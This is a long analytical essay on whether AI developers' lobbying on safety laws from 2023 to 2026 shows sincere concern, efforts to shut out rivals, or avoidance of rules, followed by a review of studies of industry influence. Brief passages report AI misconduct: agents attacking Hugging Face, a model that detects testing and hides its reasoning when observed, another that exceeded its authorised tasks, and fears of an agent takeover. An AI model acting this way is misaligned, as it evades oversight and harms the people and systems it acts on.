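Companies began lobbying over AI safety rules before most of the rules existed, so there is a longer record of what they wanted than of what the rules did. The lobbying record shows whether the large developers defended or fought the strictest clauses. Sincere concern is harder to recognise, but it should sometimes have led a company to support a rule or take a voluntary step that cost it money.

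### Licences in Washington, lobbying in Brussels

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for independent audits and a federal agency that would license the most capable AI models and revoke the licences of developers who broke its safety standards. Licensing limits who can enter a market, and George Stigler thought industries usually preferred such limits to cash subsidies. But Altman also said new rules shouldn't hold back start-ups, researchers or open-source developers working on a smaller scale, so he was also asking for a threshold below which developers wouldn't need a licence.

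Eight days later he said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then a draft. He withdrew the threat within days. The Nation asked why he would threaten to leave over regulation if AI was so dangerous, and why he had proposed a system in which only companies rich enough to invest in safety could build it. The first question suggests that OpenAI was avoiding rules and the second that it was using them against its rivals, though it could have been doing both in different places.

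Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before with a paper arguing that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not "high-risk" in itself, even if someone could put it to a high-risk use. Under OpenAI's approach, the heaviest duties would fall on a business that used the model to screen job applicants, for example, rather than on the company that trained it. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved that month did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. Other companies were also asking for this, so OpenAI's paper may not have made the difference.

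By May 2025 Altman had reversed his position on licences, and he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of a powerful model would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. If he had asked for licensing in 2023 to keep competitors out, he had more reason to ask for it in 2025, when OpenAI was much larger and better able to afford a licence. The reversal is also hard to explain if he had asked out of fear, because the models had become more capable. The simplest explanation may be that senators of both parties wanted to hear about regulation in 2023, but the party in power no longer did in 2025.

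### California's SB 1047

The first serious American test came in 2024, when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued them.

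OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that safety rules for frontier models should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Meta objected mainly to the bill's effect on open-weight models, and it had a point. If someone spent less than $10 million modifying a model, the original developer would have remained responsible for the modified copy, and Meta, unlike OpenAI, had no way to control such copies.

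That clause is the bill's best evidence for the entrenchment claim, since it would have burdened open developers more than closed ones. But OpenAI and Google, closed developers that stood to gain from the burden on Meta, tried to defeat the whole bill.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator also campaigned against SB 1047, saying that it would hurt small companies. Few start-ups spend $100 million training a model, so most would have had no duties under the bill. But many build products on larger companies' open-weight models, and these start-ups would have suffered if Meta had stopped releasing its models.

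In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. The company wanted him to remove the state's power to punish a developer before any harm had occurred, and to drop a proposed new state agency. Wiener accepted many of the changes, and on 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he added that Anthropic was not certain of this. Five days later Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have had to comply, supported the bill, though he called it a tough call. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, partly on the grounds that small specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

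Three of the largest developers the law would have covered fought it, a fourth asked for it to be weakened before giving it lukewarm support, and the owner of a fifth supported it. This does not fit well with the claim that the industry wants rules that would protect it. Anthropic's letter in July looks more like what Daniel Carpenter and David Moss called corrosive capture, in which a company weakens a rule that would bind it. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so officials who enforced them in advance might force companies to adopt useless ones. That worry was reasonable in 2024, but it also served Anthropic's interests.

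### Transparency laws, and who tried to stop them

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mostly required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI had already done both, so under its proposal the state law would have added little to its duties. (Meta had refused to sign the European code that July.)

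The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists RAISE among the transparency bills that Anthropic backed, along with SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315. But Anthropic did not back every version of RAISE. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark complained that the bill might impose multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations, and that this was a real risk for smaller companies. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, replied that it did not cover small companies.

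The clearest split between OpenAI and Anthropic came in Illinois in the spring of 2026. Wired reported that OpenAI supported SB 3444, a bill that would protect a frontier developer from liability for a catastrophe, such as the deaths of 100 people, if it had published safety reports and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. Under it, a company that carelessly let a terrorist use its model could have avoided paying the victims if it had published the required reports. The bill is hard to explain as a safety measure, because it would have removed a reason to be careful in exchange for disclosures that California already required.

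Many in the industry preferred to stop the states from legislating at all. Federal law pre-empts state laws when it overrides or forbids them. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to give companies relief from state AI laws if they worked with the federal government voluntarily, and in May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax bill. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times. Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation* reports that he wanted a national framework requiring leading firms to disclose their safety policies. He argued that a ban without one would leave the states unable to act and the country with no policy. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department, by executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court.

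People can want a single national rule without wanting a weak one. Fifty different sets of reporting forms would waste money, especially for small companies. Dean Ball has drafted a federal bill that would pre-empt state AI safety laws but, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, would keep much the same duties for the biggest companies as SB 53 and RAISE. The 2025 ban included no federal duties, so anyone who backed it was asking for fewer rules, whatever they thought about rules in principle.

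### The charges against Anthropic

Anthropic's support for state laws made it the main target of the accusation that AI companies seek regulatory capture. In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay describing his fear of what AI systems might become. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

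Amodei published a reply a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would make no sense for the company to harm them. The first point is strong, and anyone can check it in the law. The second is weaker, because Anthropic could want many start-ups to build software on Claude and still want none to train rival models.

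Yann LeCun made a more specific charge the following month. Anthropic had announced that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude to carry out a large cyberattack with very little human help. Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that LeCun, who was preparing to leave Meta, told Murphy that companies like Anthropic were using dubious studies to scare people into rules that would shut out open models. Some security researchers shared part of his complaint, because Anthropic had published few of the technical details outsiders needed to confirm the attack.

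But the laws Anthropic had backed by then had little effect on open models. SB 53 required a large open-weight developer to publish a safety plan, which Meta could easily do. LeCun's charge in 2025 was therefore based on a guess about what Anthropic would ask for next.

Anthropic's next proposal gives him a better case. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics was moving far too slowly for AI, and Anthropic published a proposed regulatory framework with the essay. Based on aircraft inspection, the framework calls for compulsory outside testing and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models. According to The Decoder, it covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

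Most start-ups would be exempt, even those that cross the low computing threshold, because a company must also meet one of the financial tests. But the agency's power to block could amount to a ban for a large company that publishes open-weight models, if the agency required safeguards that users cannot remove.

Anthropic has also reversed its position on enforcement before harm occurs. In 2024 it persuaded Wiener to weaken this kind of enforcement in SB 1047, but by 2026 it wanted an agency that could stop a release. Amodei says the risks used to be too unclear for precise rules, and that Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities disrupted cybersecurity, had since made them clear. Critics can reply that Anthropic has gone from challenger to one of the leaders, so strict rules have become more useful to it. Both changes happened over the same two years, so the timing does not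 favour either explanation.

### Money for candidates

AI companies and their investors have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a group of political funds that favours light national regulation and opposes a patchwork of state laws, started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers are Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife Anna gave $25 million. OpenAI itself did not contribute. Meta set up separate funds for state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former congressmen, one from each party, run the group.

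If the industry as a whole wanted safety laws as protection, its money should have gone mostly to politicians who write them. Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, the sponsor of RAISE, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies America's immigration police. (One of Leading the Future's donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir.)

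Neither side clearly won the first primaries. In North Carolina, a fund linked to Public First Action spent about $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, who won the Democratic nomination by about one percentage point. In Illinois, Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won her primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his. The advertisements were often about other subjects, so these results are weak evidence of what voters thought of AI rules. The Democrats won control of Congress in November, and according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, Anthropic was preparing for the change when Amodei published his principles for legislation.

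Anthropic's $20 million donation fits sincere concern, but it would also make sense for a company that expected to profit from regulation. The $125 million on the other side is much harder to reconcile with the idea that safety laws serve AI capital in general, though it fits the narrower claim that they serve Anthropic.

### What the companies asked for in autumn 2026

On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon's resignation, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and it faced a Senate investigation. It would probably have faced new rules even if it hadn't asked for them, so it had good reason to help write them. A federal law could also replace stricter state ones.

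Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* three days later. He gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build better AI (recursive self-improvement). He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet. He acknowledged that Anthropic's calls for regulation had drawn accusations of hype and regulatory capture. He preferred that the law regulate every American frontier company, because that would bind the unwilling ones too. But laws take time, he wrote, so the companies should meanwhile set voluntary standards together (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

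Musk said "Dario is right", but his endorsement was limited. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new abilities back from the public. Withholding them would not address Amodei's fear, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI before any release.

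Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. His question makes sense only if the rules would bankrupt the companies, and in that case Sacks's charge that the companies want the rules for profit must be wrong.

Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that tests some models, made a more practical criticism. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from the agency and were planning to set the terms of their own audits and choose their own auditors. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's comparison of evaluators whom Anthropic invites in to bank supervisors. Karpf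 argued that supervisors have an effect because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, and that invited evaluators have no such backing.

Amodei's sequel of 30 November goes some way to meet both objections. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles he wants Congress to apply to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Developers assess the risks of a new model before they release it, and also when they start training it or using it internally. They disclose serious incidents.
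2. A government agency, or an outside body that the government has licensed, tests and audits the models. The authorities can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with almost the same access as employees.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the regulator can extend the wait.
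5. The authorities can stop the training or use of a model whose abilities have outgrown its safeguards.

The fourth principle would probably hurt the leaders most. With a 90-day wait, a company that finishes a new frontier model every 120 days could use each model to help develop the next for only 30 days. If the rule applies only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own trial version does, a company in second place could catch up without waiting. A law designed to protect Anthropic's lead would not contain this rule. The fifth principle favours closed developers over open ones, for the same reason that the power to block in the June framework does.

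Amodei's position on state laws and lawsuits is also hard to explain as avoidance. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that companies would stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every safety rule. Continued liability is nearly the opposite of the protection OpenAI had supported in Illinois, and it answers Erick Erickson's complaint that the September essay left out liability.

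Amodei's proposals on China do look like exclusion. InfoCom reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, and act against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a better one. Chinese open-weight models cost far less to use than Claude, so Anthropic would gain commercially if their developers fell behind. Amodei's stated reason is that America can risk slowing down only if China cannot overtake it. If he is right, the restrictions are part of the safety plan and the commercial benefit is a side effect. His argument depends on whether chip controls hold China back, and governments should not rely on Anthropic to answer that.

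OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* the same day. The essay argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety measures improve. They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a limit. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

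Altman admitted this was only a high-level idea. The essay proposes shared industry standards, which a company could abandon when they became expensive unless a law required them. Brockman co-wrote the essay and is one of the largest donors to the fund that attacked the sponsor of RAISE. He may want national standards and object only to state laws, or the events of the summer may have changed his mind. His future donations will be better evidence of his views than the essay.

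Even Amodei's plan falls short of what some independent safety advocates want. He calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting with a compulsory, temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies keep for internal use. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models.

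### Acts that cost money, and acts that saved it

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to hold back development if safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026 it removed that promise, in version 3.0, for cases where it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Eight months earlier, Amodei had argued in the New York Times that laws might become necessary because companies' incentives to be open about safety could weaken as models grew more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. Weakening the promise because of competition counts against trusting Anthropic, but it supports Amodei's case for laws. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2025, when it gave itself permission to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

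Some of the companies' other decisions did cost them money. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) calls the decision expensive and admirable, but it also reports what outside testers found afterwards. Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it in September anyway.

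OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again later that month and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. By late November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, calls the latest frontier model. OpenAI therefore gave up some weeks of sales and training while rivals were releasing models. But it also avoided the lawsuits that might have followed if GPT-6.1 had broken into another company's computers, so financial caution alone might have justified the delay.

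Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run, from November to January, is smaller than it sounds. The delay is about a third of Mozilla's estimate of closed models' lead over open ones. It would be a large sacrifice if rivals kept training while Anthropic stopped its own work, but Mynavi News reports that smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It chose a 14-day wait for its trial of the waiting rule, less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants Congress to impose.

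Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new run begin. But the blog adds that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its S-1, the registration document for its share sale, filed on 26 October. The company listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors. A false statement in such a document can lead to lawsuits, so the delay was probably real, though that doesn't show that it cost Anthropic money. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, and its shares rose between 5% and 7% on the day of the second essay. An index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise doesn't measure what investors thought of the delay.

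Anthropic made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If he was right about the lead, this is the best evidence in Anthropic's favour, because the company acted before the autumn's alarm and while competitors were catching up. However, the estimate is Anthropic's own, and computing power may also have been too scarce for a wide release.

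Critics read too much into the timing of share listings. Karpf says that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's listing. A delay would not have directly made any model safer, though it would have spared the company some pressure from shareholders to hurry. OpenAI postponed its listing to 2027, citing safety and the need for government and industry to cooperate, but The American Conservative suspects that its growing losses were a bigger reason. Critics have treated both an early listing and a late one as evidence of bad faith, so the timing doesn't show whether a company is sincere.

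### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

Nvidia signed the agreement despite Jensen Huang's complaints of alarmism, and so did Meta, whose chief executive had suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. An agreement that satisfies both of them and Amodei is unlikely to require much of any of them, and a government that opposes regulation can cite it when Congress proposes a law.

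In his November essay, Amodei praised the accord for encouraging independent evaluators across the industry. But he argued that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk, which is a reason to want a law as well. Anthropic's own retreat in February is an example.

### The episodes compared

In this table, "exclusion" means seeking rules that hurt competitors, "avoidance" means escaping or weakening rules, and "concern" means acting on a sincere belief that AI is dangerous.

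| Episode | What was at stake | Who backed it | Who opposed it | Which explanation fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Senate, 2023 | Licences for the most capable models | Altman | The Nation, as protection for incumbents | Exclusion or concern, though Altman's reversal in 2025 fits neither well |
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | Treating general-purpose models as high-risk | Some European lawmakers | OpenAI | Avoidance |
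| SB 1047, 2024 | Reasonable care, audits and lawsuits | Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Avoidance for the opponents; both avoidance and concern for Anthropic |
| Ban on state laws, 2025 | Ten years without state AI rules | The House majority | Anthropic, and 99 senators | Avoidance for supporters in the industry; concern or exclusion for Anthropic |
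| SB 53 and RAISE, 2025 | Published safety plans and incident reports | Anthropic, with early doubts about RAISE | Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI sought another way to comply with SB 53 | Concern for Anthropic, with little sign of exclusion because small firms are exempt; avoidance for the others |
| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | Protection from liability for catastrophes | OpenAI | Anthropic | Avoidance |
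| Election funds, 2025–26 | Who writes AI law | Anthropic for safeguards; Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman for light national rules | Each other | Concern or exclusion for Anthropic; avoidance for the larger fund |
| Dropped pause pledge, February 2026 | Anthropic's freedom to continue without a lead | Anthropic | Safety advocates | Avoidance, under competitive pressure |
| Anthropic's proposals, June and November 2026 | Power to block models, a waiting period, chip controls on China | Anthropic | Sacks and other free-market critics | Concern for the waiting period and liability; concern and exclusion both fit the power to block and the chip controls |
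| OpenAI's proposals, September and November 2026 | National rules; limits on superintelligence | Altman and Brockman | Trump rejects new AI rules generally | Concern, or avoidance if national rules replace stricter state ones |
| Pauses and shelved models, 2026 | Weeks or months of lost progress and sales | OpenAI and Anthropic, each for its own models | Nobody had to agree | Concern, mixed with fear of lawsuits |
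| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary controls and auditors | Trump and six companies | None of the six | Mostly avoidance; some concern for Anthropic, which still wants a law |

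## Interview and media studies of industry influence

Companies do much of their persuading in private, so the episodes that reached the newspapers may not be typical. Several research teams have tried to describe the industry's influence as a whole by interviewing people who observe it, coding news reports, or counting meetings and spending. Their studies cover all kinds of AI policy, from copyright to policing, so only some of their findings concern safety rules.

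### Seventeen interviews

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The researchers spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think-tank staff, grantmakers, and four people who worked on policy in Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

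Much like Carpenter and Moss, they counted a policy as captured only if it harmed the public interest and industry had brought it about, so lobbying that fails does not qualify. Wei and colleagues listed ways in which companies might exert such influence, showed the list to each expert, and asked which mattered most in AI. The experts most often chose these:

| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
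| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Companies shape which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists meet officials in private or at dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund research or supply the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts about their models or release only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
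| Media capture | Companies pay for content, host events with news outlets or befriend journalists | 7 |

Most of the agenda-setting the experts described opposed regulation. Companies told officials that regulation would make America lose the race with China, or that safety would hold back innovation. One researcher said executives liked to promote engineers who "really understand" AI and therefore do not fear it, which is the opposite of using fear to sell a product.

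Two of the examples better support the critics of AI safety. A think-tank executive worried that voluntary promises, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, would set the agenda for later laws. An AI ethics researcher said that attention to text and image generation let police, military and surveillance uses go unnoticed. This is a distraction from present harms, though it was caused by chatbots rather than by talk of extinction.

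Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Some also feared rules that would promote one goal, such as innovation, and neglect people's rights. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it mattered. One said developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they were not trying to protect them. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. The first reason has stopped applying since 2024, because OpenAI and Anthropic now have large businesses to protect, but the second still holds at the frontier.

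Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had already been captured. Wei and colleagues warned against claiming that it had while the rules were still being debated.

Seventeen interviews are enough to identify channels of influence, but not to measure them. Wei and colleagues chose the experts partly through people they knew, so "15 of 17" is weak evidence about experts in general. The list may also have prompted some answers. Leaving out company staff removed one obvious bias, but also excluded the people who know what lobbyists are told to ask for. Wei also worked with a RAND centre that studies threats to civilisation, where people may be quicker to see danger in weak rules than in strict ones.

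### A hundred news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, used news reports as their evidence. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss articles about AI regulation. From these meetings, and from research on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals, they drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture in five groups:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and donations
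- conflicts of interest, such as officials taking jobs with companies they regulated
- market power, such as a dominant company setting the standards for everyone
- evasion of the law, including strained readings of it
- influence over research and public debate

They then looked for these patterns in 100 articles from two sources. They drew 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, all of it about capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around four events between October 2023 and March 2025: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. To find them, they searched Google News for AI policy in the United States, the EU and Britain, which gave 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters, picked out headlines containing certain words, discarded irrelevant stories and took a sample of the rest. (A summary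 by Birhane and colleagues describes all 100 articles as coming from around the four events, but only the Reuters sample was chosen that way.)

Two researchers read each article separately, noted the patterns they saw, and agreed on a final list. They found 249 cases, 79 in the 25 articles from the forum and 170 in the 75 from Reuters. Eleven articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

The most common patterns involved public argument or evasion of the law, often in disputes over antitrust, privacy, copyright or labour rules. In 49 articles, the researchers also found an argument used to justify the industry's influence. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 and then appeals to national interest and competitiveness.

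None of the 11 recurring arguments was that AI is too dangerous to leave unregulated. If warnings of catastrophe were the industry's main way of getting the rules it wanted, they would probably appear among these arguments, especially around the British summit, which was about the dangers of the most advanced models.

But the method could easily have missed them. Its list of 27 patterns includes playing down risks, but not seeking strict rules to shut out rivals. A researcher would have had to file Sam Altman's request for licences under something broader, such as lobbying or "ethics washing" (posing as a guardian of safety without doing much about it). Reuters stories were selected by words in their headlines, which included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk, but not Anthropic or "safety". A story about Anthropic supporting a bill would therefore have needed another of the listed words, such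 as "rule", in its headline. The sample also ends before Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

The coding depended heavily on judgement. On first reading, the two researchers recorded exactly the same patterns in 21 articles, shared at least one pattern in another 44, and agreed on nothing in 35. In one case, the French AI company Mistral had formed a partnership with a German defence start-up. One researcher counted this as economic coercion of the German government and the other did not. They dropped the label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat. Such discussion corrects mistakes, but it may also lead colleagues who share a view of the industry to agree on a mistake. Birhane and colleagues have a strong view of the industry and want policymakers to treat corporate capture as an emergency. Another team using the same list might well have reached a different total.

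The choice of articles affected the results even more. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of those from Reuters, though lobbyists were presumably no less active in the weeks Reuters covered. A copyright lawsuit is public and makes the news, whereas a private meeting with an official usually goes unreported, so the study is a better guide to what gets reported than to what companies do most. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

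### Meetings and money

Public registers record some meetings that newspapers miss. For its report *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 2023 meetings about the AI Act. Business interests had 66% of the meetings with members of the European Parliament and 86% of those with senior European Commission officials. Wei and colleagues cite a later count by the group, in which industry had 77% of senior Commission members' meetings on AI that year.

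According to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*, technology companies' annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million by 2025. The number of full-time lobbyists rose from 699 to 890. Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million* gives a lower figure for 2026, but its ranking excludes anyone spending less than €1 million, so the figure does not mean that spending halved.

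In the United States, the companies that warn most about AI spend much less on lobbying than the older technology giants. Meta spent $26.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Amazon $17.9 million and Alphabet (Google's parent company) $13.1 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

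Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI then set records in the third quarter, spending $2.11 million and $1.53 million on lobbying. Nvidia spent $2.15 million. The three filings add up to $5.79 million, but the watchdog group that analysed them gave a total of $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia's use of a different definition of lobbying from the other two, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

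Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group campaigning for AI safeguards, told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Lobbying filings cannot support that claim because, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out, listing a bill as a lobbying topic does not show whether the company supported it. OpenAI's topics included safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. A company that wanted to slow down safely would list both, but so would a company that wanted a cartel. Anthropic, which has publicly backed several safety laws, has also outspent OpenAI on lobbying in every quarter of 2026 so far.

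### From access to results

None of these studies systematically compares the rules that industry defeated with those it failed to stop. The comparison matters because companies can get most of the meetings and still lose. The EU, for instance, adopted duties for general-purpose models despite all the meetings in 2023. Suppose that business lobbyists have 80% of the meetings on each of ten bills and get their way on five. A campaign group that studies only those five will find heavy lobbying before every victory, but it would have found just as much before every defeat.

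In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening several digital laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares these proposals with the industry's lobbying papers to try to connect lobbying with results. Seven of the eight major changes the two groups examined were close to what technology companies had asked for, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026).

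Some of the Commission's proposals closely match what industry requested. DigitalEurope, a trade association, asked the EU to say that data with the names replaced by codes is not personal data for a company that cannot identify the people in it, and the Commission proposed something very similar. Other proposals match less closely. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests for their own data if answering took disproportionate effort. The Commission instead proposed letting companies refuse people who abuse the right, a change the German government had also lobbied for. The two groups also concede that insurers, rather than technology companies, seem to have been decisive in weakening the rules on automated decisions. Where the wording is similar, a company got something it wanted, but the Commission may have had other reasons for agreeing.

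The most recent study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the idea that companies gain influence because officials depend on them for expertise, a dependence that also worries Dickinson. It examines 2,664 public comments on 40 requests for comment about AI from American federal agencies. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence, their comments should have been full of it. But in comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

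Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign that companies use comments alone to control what regulators know. Citations are an imperfect measure, though, because a company can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything. Businesses also speak through trade associations, which cited more legal and government sources than individual companies did. A company whose lobbyists meet regulators in person may not need to put its best evidence in writing.

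### One industry, several aims

The interviews and news reports suggest that the industry mostly wants fewer or weaker rules. This is evidence against the idea that the industry is driving safety regulation. Even Ball, who argues against a central AI regulator, says that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

However, both studies describe the industry as a whole, which can obscure a company whose aims differ from the rest. Birhane and colleagues group Anthropic with Meta, Nvidia and DeepSeek as "Big AI". If nine companies fight a bill and a tenth supports it because it would hurt the other nine, a count of tactics across all ten will correctly show that the industry overall opposes regulation, but it will miss that the tenth company is seeking protection from its competitors.

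One company can also want both at once. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors have to catch up. Such a rule could be too weak to protect the public and still be expensive for a newcomer to comply with.

This suggests comparing what a company asks for with what it already does. Anthropic was already publishing safety plans, so SB 53 fits the staffer's description fairly well, apart from its exemption for small companies. The waiting period Amodei proposed in November does not fit, because it was much longer than the one Anthropic was trying out.

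## Funding, share ownership and resignations

Foundations pay for much of the research, testing and journalism on AI risks, and critics on the right say the money can be traced back to Anthropic. Donors and the groups they fund publish enough information to check much of this.

### Who pays for AI safety

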